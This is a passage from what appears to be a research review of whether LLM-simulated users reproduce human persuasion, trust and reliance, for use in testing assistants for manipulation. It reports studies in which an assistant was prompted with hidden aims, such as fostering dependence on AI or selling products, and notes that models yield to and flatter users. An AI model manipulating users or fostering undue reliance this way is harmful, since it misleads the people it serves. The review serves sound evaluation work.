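A larger set of human judgements comes from the same Reddit forum as the comments used by Pohl and colleagues. Users there post an opinion with their reasons and award a symbol, the delta, to a reply that changes their view. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, paired 3,016 replies that had earned a delta with replies to the same posts that had not. They told eight language models to play the original poster and judge whether each reply changed their view.

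Agreement with the real posters, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Since exactly half of the replies had succeeded, this means the models judged between 54% and 59% of them correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The models made similar numbers of mistakes but of very different kinds. From the error rates, one can work out how many of the same replies each model accepted:

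| Who judged | Share of replies that changed the view |
|---|---|
| Real posters | 50% |
| GLM-4.7, as the poster | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as the poster | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as an observer | 20% |

In the last row, the model predicted whether the reply would change someone else's view. All eight models were more resistant when asked this way. Changing only the perspective in the prompt took Gemini from accepting four replies in five to one in five, a larger difference than most persuasion experiments are likely to find between two assistants. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model in the poster's role faces the argument directly and tends to give in, as models often do with real users.

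These figures probably understate how well a good simulator could do. The models had no information about the posters beyond what the posters had written, and a reply without a delta may still have persuaded the poster later in the discussion. Other people might also find it hard to guess which of two replies changed a stranger's mind. But the models agreed with one another much more than with the posters, so random noise in the human data cannot fully explain why the models and posters disagreed.

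People and the models playing them differed partly in which kinds of argument persuaded them. People were more likely to be persuaded by replies that brought in new material, while models were more likely to be persuaded by replies whose wording overlapped with the original post. Purely emotional appeals changed the view of 42% of posters and 24% of the models playing them, but only about 60 replies were purely emotional, so the size of that gap is uncertain. Appeals to credibility, such as personal expertise or a cited authority, influenced models more than people when a reply combined them with other appeals.

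The human conversations in PersuasionTrace suggest something similar about credibility. Among 32 people, those whose persuader relied more on authority changed their beliefs slightly less. The association was barely significant, and the persuader's style wasn't randomly assigned, but Moore and colleagues found the same association in 750 earlier debates. If simulated users generally overrate expertise and underrate emotion, a test will overstate the risk from an assistant that poses as a doctor and understate the risk from one that plays on fear or loneliness.

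### Predicting a shift from the transcript

*The Hidden Puppet Master* had models predict changes in people's beliefs, which is an easier task than playing the user. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o advise people on everyday matters such as loneliness, investing and privacy. In some conditions, it also pursued a hidden aim, such as making the person more dependent on AI or selling them something. Four models later read each conversation and the person's first rating of a related belief, then predicted the person's second rating.

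The real transcript often contains strong clues about belief change, because people say when they agree or object. Even with these clues, the four models' predictions correlated only moderately with the real changes in belief. A simulated user has no such clues and must produce the objections itself.

These correlations look weaker when the models are compared with a baseline that always predicts no change. People's ratings moved by almost 16 points on average, in either direction, so the baseline's average error would be almost 16 points. The average error was 14.3 points for GPT-4o, 15.6 for DeepSeek-V3.1, 15.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 16.6 for Llama 3.1 70B. Only GPT-4o clearly beat the baseline. The other three partly predicted who would move more than whom but were poor at predicting how far.

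Age, personality and other personal details did not consistently help here either. They raised DeepSeek's correlation from 0.38 to 0.42 but hardly changed the other three models' correlations. The models were most accurate when the assistant tailored its advice to the person with a harmful aim, and least accurate when it did so with a good aim. Shen and colleagues suggest that open manipulation is easier to interpret. If so, a simulator that performs well against obvious manipulation may still do badly against the subtle kind, which is the most important to catch in a safety test.

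### Agreement with the group

People also change their minds when they learn what others think. In an earlier experiment, participants rated a political statement from 0 to 4, saw other people's ratings and reasons, and could then revise their own. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with simulated twins of 341 participants, built from demographics and personality scores using 12 open models. The twins rated the statements on immigration and on oil and fuel.

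Overall, the twins changed their ratings more than people did. Conformity was measured as the correlation between each change and the gap between the group's average and the starting rating. This correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight, and reached 0.55 for a small Llama model. The exception, a small Qwen model, showed no conformity.

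The twins had to produce their own starting views, which exaggerates some of the differences. On the 0–4 scale, people's first ratings averaged about 2.3, while those from the larger of OpenAI's two open models averaged 1.2. A twin that starts that far from everyone else has to change its rating more to match theirs. Two-thirds of the statements were false, and Proma and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models may have rejected them because they identified them as false, much as GPT-6 Luna corrected opinions it was supposed to hold. Repeating the experiment with each twin starting from its person's real first rating would show how much of the conformity remains.

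The network results matter for testing assistants that tell users what "most people" think. If simulated users follow a majority more readily than people do, the test will overstate how much this claim sways people. A developer can't assume the test overstates the effect of other tactics too, since the same simulators may underestimate the effect of an emotional appeal.

### Agreeable, stable and easily moved

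Some of these results seem to contradict each other, but they can all be true because the studies measured different things. Simulated users flatter the assistant, yet the twins in Pohl and colleagues' study changed their opinions in small steps, and an ordinary simulator in PersuasionTrace went from 3% to 92% after someone repeated a sentence.

Simulated users are agreeable mainly in what they say. A simulated user can thank the assistant for an excellent point and then change its rating by one step or not at all. A judge that infers belief from the transcript will mistake this politeness for persuasion. Also asking for a rating helps distinguish the two, provided that people have answered the same question.

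Stability concerns how much belief change varies across a population. If seven of ten people keep their opinion and three move by two points, the average change is 0.6 points. The average is the same if four of their ten simulated twins keep their opinion and six move by one point. But twice as many twins as people changed their minds, and none of the twins made the two-point change that would worry a safety team. A simulator can therefore match the average change even though too many of its twins change their minds and those that do change too little.

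The difference between 3% and 92% may also be due to how the arguments were delivered. Pohl and colleagues described a person in the prompt and asked a model to predict the rating that person would give after reading three comments addressed to nobody in particular. In PersuasionTrace, the persuader spoke directly to the simulated user and pressed the same point turn after turn. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this matters, because models gave in far more often when they were the target of an argument than when they observed it. The rating scales also differed, and no study has run the same people and twins through both designs, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

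In every design, simulators were poor at predicting which arguments would change a given person's mind. Their results are therefore hard to correct by making them more stubborn overall. A simulator told to resist might stop yielding both to empty repetition and to the emotional appeal that would have worked on a real user. Its average belief change could then match people's even though a nagging assistant still changed its beliefs more than a skilled manipulator did.

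## Experiments on trust and reliance

Trust has wider effects than a change in a single belief because it affects how a person treats every answer an assistant gives. Someone who has stopped checking its answers can be misled about subjects the assistant has never raised before. To learn whether simulated users come to trust an assistant as people do, researchers have to record both what users say about it and what they do with its answers, because the two often differ.

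### Stated trust and reliance

*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) applies Lee and See's definitions of trust and reliance to everyday chatbot use. Trust is the attitude that an agent will help someone reach a goal under uncertainty, and reliance is the decision to use what the agent produces. The important kind of reliance in a manipulation test is using an answer without checking it. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but they have to observe behaviour to measure reliance.

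*PaperTrail* (2026) presents an interface that links each claim in a model's answer to evidence in scientific papers. People who used it trusted the model less, but the study found no significant change in how much they relied on it. The study had only about 26 participants, some of whom ran short of time, so it could have missed a moderate change. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), an interview-style survey, some people claimed to verify a model's output completely but accepted its summaries uncritically.

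Reliance is also easy to mismeasure. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment that records whether people choose the same answer as the chatbot. People may agree with the chatbot because they looked the answer up and found that it was right, so a tester also needs to know whether they checked.

The only comparison of simulated and human answers to a trust questionnaire is rough. De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 fill in a draft trust scale 800 times and plotted a sample of its answers beside those of 521 people who had used LLMs. The patterns were similar on some items and differed on others, most clearly on "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine". De Duro and colleagues suggest that people may have reacted to the opening clause, while GPT-4 may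 have considered the whole sentence. A simulated user that reads a questionnaire more carefully than people do will give different answers even if its level of trust is the same. The study also measured trust only once, so it doesn't show how trust changes over time.

### How people's trust rises and falls

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured trust 40 times in a session of about half an hour. The 75 participants had to identify which of two pictures they had seen earlier. Each time, they chose a picture, saw an automated aid's recommendation, made a final choice, learned whether it was correct, and then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

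| The aid's advice | What the person did | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Was right already | +1.2 |
| Right | Was wrong and ignored the advice | +1.6 |
| Right | Was wrong and switched | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Was right and ignored the advice | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Was wrong already | −4.2 |
| Wrong | Was right and switched | −5.0 |

One error lowered trust about as much as three correct recommendations raised it. If the size of these changes stayed constant, trust would hold steady with an aid that was right roughly three times in four. The final ratings fit that estimate. After 40 trials, trust averaged 57 for an aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 at 80% and 82 at 90%. A simulated user whose trust rises and falls at the same rate would therefore regain trust too quickly after an error.

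People also judged the aid by how its advice affected their own answers. The aid lost 5.0 points when its bad advice led someone to abandon a correct answer, but 3.7 when the person ignored the advice, although it was equally wrong in both cases. A simulator that tracks only the assistant's accuracy would not reproduce this difference.

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied the recovery of trust, which they measured with bets instead of ratings. Participants saw 60 answers from an AI system, each with a stated confidence level. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then saw the result. For one group, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong but shown with high confidence. For the other 55 answers, the stated confidence was a useful guide to whether the answer was right.

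Five confident errors reduced the average bet from about 7 cents to 5. Bets then stayed low, averaging 5.4 cents up to the fortieth question and 5.3 cents over the last 20. In a group that saw no such errors, the averages were 6.6 and 6.8 cents. One confident error had a much smaller effect, and seven or nine reduced bets no more than five did. People lost less trust in the system when it gave correct answers with low confidence.

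A bet measures how well people think they can tell when the system is right. That makes it an imperfect measure of reliance, because someone could bet 10 cents that the system was wrong. Dhuliawala and colleagues also ran the whole experiment in about seven minutes, so 45 good answers in a row may restore less trust than a week of ordinary use would.

The experiments that ran over several days are older and concern machinery. Yang and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days. Their trust in a pump rose slowly while it worked and dropped sharply after each of two faults. Yang and colleagues also cite later work in which the average person's trust levelled off with repeated use of the same system, so a simulated user's trust should not rise by a fixed amount every day.

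In both modern experiments, participants learned at once whether they were right, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine or a tax rule may never find out. Feedback strongly affects trust. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), trust generally rose as people saw that a system was accurate and dropped after it did worse than they would have done alone. *When AI Persuades* (2026) tested persuasive explanations of wrong answers. People tended to trust the next answer less after detecting a longer run of these attacks (a correlation of −0.28) and more after a longer run of correct explanations (0.32).

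A successful manipulator avoids detection, so people's trust in it may never drop as it does in these experiments. A simulated user that spots the assistant's errors from its own knowledge, as GPT-6 Luna did, could lose trust over errors that a real user would not notice.

### Simulated reliance in 15 conditions

The most direct test of simulated reliance is Wang and Hu's (2026) *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, which used published results from the *Rel-A.I.* experiment. In that experiment, 50 people saw a question and only the start of an AI agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's". Each person then chose whether to rely on the agent's answer without seeing the rest or look up the answer themselves. The questions covered five subjects, and the openings expressed strong, moderate or weak certainty, giving 15 conditions with one human reliance rate each.

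Wang and Hu put the same 90 questions to open language models in two ways. In the first, they repeatedly asked a model to write its decision. In the second, they had the model choose between options A and B and recorded the probability it gave each letter. Option A meant relying on the answer in half the prompts and looking it up in the other half.

Averaging the published rates over the five subjects shows where people and models differed most:

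| Certainty of the opening | People | Mistral Small (A/B) | Qwen 72B (A/B) | Phi 3.5 mini (written) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 87% | 43% | 35% | 93% |
| Moderate | 54% | 33% | 22% | 93% |
| Weak | 9% | 11% | 0% | 77% |

Mistral Small, the most accurate of the counterbalanced simulators, missed the 15 human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points. This is only slightly better than predicting 50% in every condition, which would miss by about 27 points. Qwen 72B did worse than that baseline, missing by 30.9 points.

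Nearly all of Mistral Small's error came from confident and moderately confident answers. People accepted answers that opened confidently almost nine times in ten, while Mistral Small accepted them less than half the time. In a manipulation test, such a simulator would understate the harm from an assistant that states falsehoods confidently. Phi 3.5 mini accepted almost every answer, even those that opened with doubt, and would make a careful assistant look as influential as an overconfident one.

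The simulators did better at ordering the 15 conditions, where their rank correlation with people was 0.84 for Mistral Small and 0.87 for Qwen 72B. Most of this agreement comes from ranking confident answers above doubtful ones, which is easy. But people relied on confident answers about law 83.3% of the time, while Qwen 72B did so 1.8% of the time.

### Why predicting no difference did better

Wang and Hu also tested whether the simulators reproduced differences between subjects, such as people's greater reliance on the agent in mathematics than in law. The five subjects form ten pairs at each of three levels of certainty, which gives 30 differences. Mistral Small's simulated differences were off by an average of 8.3 points, while the average error from assuming no differences would be 4.6 points.

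The 4.6 is the average size of the human differences, because a prediction of zero is off by the true difference. A simulator is more accurate than zero for a given pair only if its difference goes in the right direction and is less than twice the true size. Mistral Small often failed one of these conditions. With moderately certain answers, people relied on the agent 7.1 points more in algebra than in philosophy, while Mistral Small relied on it 17.3 points more in philosophy. Its error was therefore 24.4 points, compared with 7.1 for a prediction of zero.

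The smallest model, Qwen 0.5B, chose to look up every answer in every condition. It therefore showed no differences between subjects, and its error on differences was also 4.6, lower than that of any larger model, although its reliance rates were wrong by 50 points. A simulator can have a small error on differences simply because it doesn't respond to anything, so testers should always report that error together with the error on rates.

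To estimate how closely a second human study would match the first, Wang and Hu drew two hypothetical samples from the published rates. These differed by 3.5 points on average, barely a point better than assuming no difference, and only eight of the 30 human differences were clearly distinguishable from zero. The human data can rule out a simulator that misses by 8.3 points, but they could hardly confirm that a better one was accurate on this measure. Certainty is a more useful test because it had a large effect on people, changing their reliance by 77 points, while it changed Mistral Small's by 32.

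Small changes to the prompt had effects as large as those under study. Swapping the two letters changed Mistral Small's reliance rates by 7.6 points on average. Giving Phi 3.5 mini personas that varied in trivia knowledge, checking habits and chatbot use cut its error on rates from 37.8 to 20.0 points but raised its error on differences from 10.3 to 17.2 points.

Wang and Hu also changed the agent's stated speciality while keeping the question the same. Mistral Small relied on a confident agent 13.3 points more when the agent's speciality matched the question. People may well do the same, but *Rel-A.I.* always paired each question with the matching speciality, so there is no human figure for comparison.

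These results apply to a narrow set of models and choices. Wang and Hu tested only open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and none of the leading commercial systems. They had the 15 averages but not each person's choices, so they could not measure how well the models matched individual people. They also had to reconstruct which opening went with which question. Each choice was separate, and nobody learned whether the agent was right, so trust could not build over time. Wang and Hu disclose that AI research agents helped substantially with the experiments and the writing, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

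### Whether role-players act on what they state

Economists have long used the trust game to measure trust through behaviour. The first player receives a sum, say $10, and decides how much to send to a second player. The experimenter triples that amount, and the second player decides how much to return. Sending more shows more trust, though it may also reflect generosity or a willingness to take risks.

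In 2024, Xie and colleagues used trust games to compare language models with people. Chu and Huang (2026) write in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* that this work identified biases related to who the partner was. Later researchers asked whether a model's play follows from its own account of how people behave.

In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) first asked three open models how traits such as age, education and openness to experience affect trust. The same models then played the first player as 50 different personas. When asked to predict dollar amounts, the models systematically exaggerated how much the traits would affect payments. In all three models, the predicted share of the variation in payments explained by openness differed from the simulated share by more than 50 percentage points.

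The researchers then put a ranking of the groups into the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B's payments followed the model's own ranking fairly closely, with a rank correlation of 0.80, but the correlation fell to 0.30 when the researchers altered the ranking slightly. Gemma 2 27B's payments followed neither ranking. A tester who writes into the prompt that older users trust the assistant more therefore can't assume that the older simulated users will act that way.

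Mannekote and colleagues also had models forecast their own payments over up to six rounds to a partner that always returned the same small sum. The forecasts were usually less accurate for rounds further ahead. This matters for multi-session tests because a developer might try to save time by asking a simulated user what it would do next month.

Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, found a similar gap in conversation. They surveyed simulated people one at a time, paired them to talk, and had a judge model score their agreement from 1 to 5. In a closer look at Gemma 3 12B, they found that instructing agents to hold a strong view raised agreement by 0.20 points, even between agents with opposite views. Among the most opposed pairs, those least open to persuasion agreed the most. A simulated user that reports low trust could likewise drift into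 going along with the assistant.

Neither team compared its agents with people doing the same tasks, and both used small or older open models. A mismatch between a simulator's questionnaire answers and its behaviour doesn't by itself make it unrealistic, since the people in *PaperTrail* reported less trust without clearly relying less. A realistic simulator would show the same gap between reported trust and reliance as people do, and measuring that gap requires questionnaire and behavioural data from the same people.

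### Trust between AI agents

Several researchers have studied how models show trust when they are not playing a person. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Yujiao Chen (2026) had copies of a model play a survival game with a scripted teammate. Checking the teammate's work cost a coin, and acting on a wrong answer could be fatal. Chen compared how often each model checked with and without memory of earlier games. When the teammate was always right, four of the six models checked about 60–85% less often with memory than without it. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks a game to 1.3, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still made 5.7.

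After a failure, suspicion faded more slowly than trust had formed, and it persisted more when failures were close together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed 57% of its later checks at the teammate when it had failed in two consecutive games, compared with 24% when the two failures were far apart.

The slow recovery of trust resembles what Dhuliawala and colleagues found in people. But Chen measured how models treat one another when their survival in a game is at stake, and didn't ask them to behave like people. The result can't show that a simulated user would lose as much trust as a person would, or regain it at the same speed.

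Chu and Huang compared seven models with the best possible policy rather than with people. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at every stage in 96.9% of 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about whether to rely on, check or help a partner. Most of the other models checked unnecessarily. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 26 of the 32 cases where checking was not worthwhile. Both habits are reasons to doubt that the models would simulate people well. People forgive errors that happen not to hurt them, but a model that reasons its way to the best policy would not.

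### The missing comparison over several sessions

A limited search found no study that compares simulated and human trust over several sessions. The month-long chatbot trials tracked attachment and loneliness, and the experiments on errors either ended within an hour or used machinery. The comparison is especially needed because a model keeps no memory of its own between sessions, as *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) points out, and no one knows whether a written history affects it the way weeks of use affect a person.

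An experiment to fill this gap could run for eight sessions over four weeks. In each session, people would ask a scripted assistant ten questions. They could accept each answer or pay 2 cents to see the correct one, and they would lose 10 cents for each wrong answer they accepted. Someone who cares only about the money should pay to check when they think the chance of an error is above 20%. The share of answers accepted would measure reliance, and a rating from 0 to 100 at the end of each session would measure stated trust.

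The researchers would randomly assign people to four versions of the assistant:

- It makes no errors.
- It makes three errors in the third session, and participants learn of each one at once.
- It makes the same three errors spread over the third, fifth and seventh sessions, again with feedback.
- It makes three errors in the third session, and only those who pay to check find out.

The last version is the closest to manipulation, because people who already trust the assistant never discover that they were wrong. The questions should be about invented facts. Dhuliawala and colleagues switched to fictional questions after participants looked up the answers to real ones. Fictional questions would also stop a simulator from spotting errors with knowledge that the user it simulates lacks.

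Each participant would have a digital twin, built only from information collected before the first session. The twin would receive the same replies, errors and feedback as the participant, in the same order. Researchers could then check whether people and twins rank the four versions the same way and whether the twins of people who keep checking also keep checking. They could also compare how far reliance drops after the errors and how many sessions it takes to recover. A second group of people on the same schedule would show how much two human samples differ, which Wang and Hu could only estimate.

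With 200 people in each group making one choice per session, the difference between two groups near 50% reliance would have a standard error of 5 points. If each person made ten independent choices per session, the standard error would fall to 1.6 points. Because one person's choices are not independent, the actual standard error would be between these two values. The experiment would need 800 people, fewer than the 981 who completed the ChatGPT trial, and would not put them at risk because the errors would be about invented facts.

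## Comparisons of interview-based and demographic personas

A language model can imitate a particular person only as far as its prompt describes them. Many of the twins in the experiments above were built from little more than demographics and a short personality test, which might explain some of their errors. A two-hour interview gives the model far more information, and twins built from interviews answer surveys more like their human counterparts, but this doesn't show that they would respond to a manipulative assistant as those people would.

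### Five kinds of persona

Testers can choose among five kinds of persona, listed here in order of the data they need:

- Demographics: a few facts such as age, gender, race and political party.
- An invented biography: a life story that a designer or a language model makes up to fit those facts, as in the 30-day companion test by Shen, Li and colleagues.
- Scales: a real person's answers to questionnaires about personality and attitudes.
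- Behavioural records: traces that people leave anyway, such as purchases or film reviews.
- A long interview: a real person's account of their life and opinions.

An invented biography adds detail but no information about a real individual, so it cannot produce a digital twin. Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) tested whether such biographies help simulate groups in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet predict how demographic groups answered five surveys, and measured the share of answers that would have to change for the prediction to match the real distribution. On the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, this error was 15.1% with one demographic fact in the prompt and 16.0% with a biography Claude had invented. The biographies did worse than the single fact on four of the five surveys.

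Behavioural records did not help much either. On the GSS, the error was 16.3% with personas inferred from shopping histories and 16.9% with personas inferred from film reviews, no better than when the model had no information about the group. The model had to guess each shopper's or reviewer's demographics, and wrong guesses put personas in the wrong groups. Results improved substantially when Lee and colleagues supplied the true demographics. Personas based on people's answers to other questions in the same survey generalised better, and improved as the model received more answers. These results are about groups, so they don't show whether a person's purchases predict how that person would answer.

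### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of interview-based personas. The researchers have since revised it using a newer model. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. It asked 99 scripted questions about their lives, health, money and politics, and an average of 82 follow-ups. Each person gave about 6,500 words in reply.

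Participants then answered the core questions of the GSS and a 44-item personality test, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. Claude Opus 5.5 simulated each person from five personas, and the prompt never included the answer the model had to predict.

| Information in the prompt | GSS answers matched | Average error in games (0–1) | Median exaggeration of experimental effects |
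|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 | 8.2 times |
| A paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% | 0.27 | 5.8 times |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 | 5.5 times |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 | 5.2 times |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 | 4.9 times |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 | Not applicable |

A program that always picked the sample's most common answer would match 59.3% of GSS answers. Demographic personas beat that baseline by about one percentage point, and interview-based personas by ten. The correlation between a person's five personality trait scores and the simulated scores was 0.73 with demographic personas and 0.83 with interview-based ones, compared with 0.95 when people retook the test.

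Much of this gain remained when the researchers shortened the interview transcripts. The model still matched 67.1% of GSS answers after they removed a random 80% of each transcript. It matched 68.7% when given bullet-point summaries, which keep the facts but lose the person's way of speaking, so it was relying mainly on what people said.

Some questions were easy for a model that had read the interview transcript. In a check on 200 participants, the transcript stated the answer to 10.5% of the questions and stated or implied it for 41.4%. For example, someone who has been on disability benefits for 17 years almost certainly has no supervisor at work. Interview-based personas still did about five points better than demographic ones on the questions that the transcript did not clearly answer.

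### The 85% figure

Accounts of this research often describe interview-based twins as 85% accurate. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) points out that this figure is normalised. With the current version's retest rate of 79.5%, it would mean that twins matched about 68% of answers.

Park and colleagues now report a normalised accuracy for interview-based personas of 0.83 with GPT-4o and 0.88 with Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 0.71 and 0.77 for demographic personas. Always guessing the most common answer would score 0.75, slightly better than GPT-4o with demographic personas. These scores exclude 27 questions that the interview had in effect already asked, such as those about marital status and political party. Including them would raise the interview-based personas' raw accuracy with Opus from 69.4% to 72.4%.

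### Choices with money at stake

The interviews did little to improve predictions in the economic games. Every persona's average error was close to the 0.28 expected from predicting the average choice for everyone. In the trust game, the correlation between the amount a person sent and the amount their twin sent was 0.13 with an interview and 0.05 with demographics. People's own choices two weeks apart correlated at 0.50. The model found a basis in the transcripts for predicting people's choices in the games in only 5.5% of cases.

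The experiments tested responses to a change in circumstances, which is closer to influence. In one, power made people less trusting by 0.33 standard deviations, but the effect in interview-based twins was 1.73 standard deviations. The experimental condition almost completely determined what demographic twins chose. All 513 in one condition chose the same option, while only one of 539 in the other condition did. Across the five experiments, the effects in interview-based twins correlated at 0.91 with those in people, though five experiments are too few to establish that simulators rank effects reliably.

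Part of the exaggeration comes from how researchers calculate effect sizes. They divide the difference between conditions by the spread of answers, and simulated answers vary too little, which inflates the result. In the four experiments with clear human effects, the small spread accounted for 36% of the exaggeration for interview-based personas. The rest came from larger differences between conditions, so these personas also responded more strongly than people.

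### Digital twins in new situations

*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset by Toubia, Gui and colleagues, uses questionnaires instead of interviews. More than 2,000 Americans answered over 500 questions about their personality, thinking and economic preferences, which took almost two and a half hours in total. According to Peng and colleagues, who include several of the dataset's creators, digital twins built from these answers reached 72% accuracy on questions kept out of the prompt, or 88% of people's own test-retest accuracy.

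That 72% is not comparable with the 69.4% for interviews because its accuracy measure gives partial credit. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 83%. In the follow-up by Peng and colleagues, random answers scored 62.9% on the same measure.

The follow-up tested the same people and their GPT-4.1 twins in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share misinformation.

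| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.001 |

Compared with demographics, the full questionnaires improved the correlation but did not significantly improve accuracy. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people who rate themselves 2 and 4. Their demographic twins might both answer 3, while their full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order. Finding the most vulnerable users depends on getting that order right, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

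Some studies report much higher correlations because they correlate answers across questions for each person. Most people agree with some statements more than others, so a twin can do well on this measure with little information about the person it simulates. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated both kinds of correlation and found that those across questions were consistently higher than those across people. With the *Twin-2K-500* data, most correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than chance.

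Zhang and Ma also compared twins with people on 16 well-known biases. The best of six models, DeepSeek V4-Flash, reproduced 11, and the others reproduced between five and seven. In one test, people were given a number, the anchor, before being asked how many African countries there are. People's estimates tend to move towards an anchor, but several models usually gave the correct answer, 54, whatever the anchor was. A manipulation test with such twins would miss the effect of a misleading number. Peng and colleagues found that twins strongly preferred the default option in a classic experiment but not in a new one. The classic result was probably in the model's training data, so a tester should not validate a simulator on famous experiments.

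More personal data was not always better. In tests of personality prediction, Zhang and Ma found that answers to closely related scales did almost as well as the full set of information, while demographics did clearly worse. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that answers from the same survey make better personas than film reviews.

Rich personas improved accuracy much more for Park and colleagues than for Peng and colleagues. This may be because GSS questions resemble one another and overlap with the subjects of the interview, whereas many of Peng's 19 new studies asked people to react to unfamiliar material. The two teams also measured accuracy differently, which could contribute to the gap. The age of the model is an unlikely explanation, since survey answers raised GPT-4o's GSS accuracy by almost nine points over demographics. A conversation with a manipulative assistant is more like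 the new studies than like answering more GSS questions.

### From survey answers to susceptibility

Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, separates a person's dispositions and memories from the way experience changes them. A questionnaire or interview records mainly the dispositions and memories. Susceptibility to an assistant belongs to the way people change, and a simple model shows why the two need separate tests:

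Yᵢⱼ = aᵢ + bᵢTᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here Yᵢⱼ is person i's belief after session j, and aᵢ is what they would normally believe. T is 1 if the assistant was manipulative and 0 if it was neutral, and e is random variation. The person's susceptibility, bᵢ, is how much manipulation changes their belief. Surveys test whether a twin's a is accurate, but its b could still be wrong.

Suppose Ann and Ben both rate a claim at 40 out of 100, and so do their simulated twins. A manipulative assistant moves Ann to 70 and Ben to 42, but it moves both twins to 56. The twins match Ann's and Ben's starting opinions but not how susceptible each of them is to manipulation.

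The experiments by Park and colleagues can't fill this gap. Most of them showed each participant the same single condition in the original test and the retest, so they can't be used to calculate an individual's b. The researchers could still make 30 comparisons of effects between groups, such as men and women or younger and older people. Demographic personas produced 12 statistically reliable differences, none of which appeared in people. Interview-based personas produced 10, eight of which did not appear in people. Across all 30 comparisons, the simulated differences correlated with the human ones at 0.28 for interview-based personas and −0.06 for demographic personas.

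This is the best evidence in these data for interviews as a guide to susceptibility, but it is weak. People showed only two reliable differences, and chance alone would produce about 1.5, so the personas had hardly any real differences to match. Pohl and colleagues found that adding demographics and personality scores did not consistently improve the accuracy of simulated average opinions after persuasion, but they did not try interviews.

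Privacy experiments are closer to manipulation tests, because they vary how a request is made and measure how much people disclose. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned 15 human studies into 30 tests. Twelve models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100. Personas adapted to the scenario substantially raised scores on behaviour tests, but their effect on attitude tests depended on the model.

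The scoring makes the gain on behaviour hard to interpret. The score depends on r, the rate of a behaviour in one condition divided by the rate in the other. When the effect goes in the right direction, the score is 50 + 50 × ln(r)/ln(100), up to a maximum of 100. The formula doesn't include the ratio measured in people, so a persona could score higher by exaggerating their reactions. If a casual website made people 1.4 times as likely to disclose something, a simulator that matched them exactly would score 54, while one with a ratio of 63 would score 95.

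### An experiment on individual susceptibility

To compare the two persona types directly, researchers would need to expose the same people to influence many times. They could interview 300 people and then invite them to 16 short sessions over eight weeks. Each session would concern a different low-stakes claim with reasonable evidence on both sides, so that nobody would leave with a harmful false belief. In a random half of the sessions, the assistant would press the claim with emotional appeals, and in the rest it would give neutral information. People would rate the claim before and after each session. A person's susceptibility would be their average change in rating under pressure minus their average change with neutral information.

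Repeated sessions reduce the noise in each person's score. Suppose true susceptibility varies between people with a standard deviation of 8 points, and each person's changes vary randomly between sessions with a standard deviation of 10 points. With one session of each kind, the noise in a person's score has a variance of 200, while true susceptibility has a variance of 64. Even a twin that matched each person's true susceptibility perfectly would then correlate at only 0.49 with the measured scores (the square root of 64/264). Eight sessions of each kind would reduce the noise variance to 25 and raise that limit to 0.85.

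Every participant would have a demographic twin and an interview-based twin. Both would start each session from the participant's real first rating and talk to the same assistant. A third twin would receive the interview of a stranger with the same demographics. If it predicted susceptibility as well as the interview-based twin, the interview's advantage over demographics alone would come from the longer, more natural description rather than from information about the participant.

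With 300 people, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.06. The experiment could probably distinguish a correlation of 0.3 for interview-based personas from 0.1 for demographic ones, but not 0.15 from 0.1. Researchers should randomise the order of the sessions and compare early sessions with late ones, because people may learn to distrust a pushy assistant.

### Stereotypes and missing extremes

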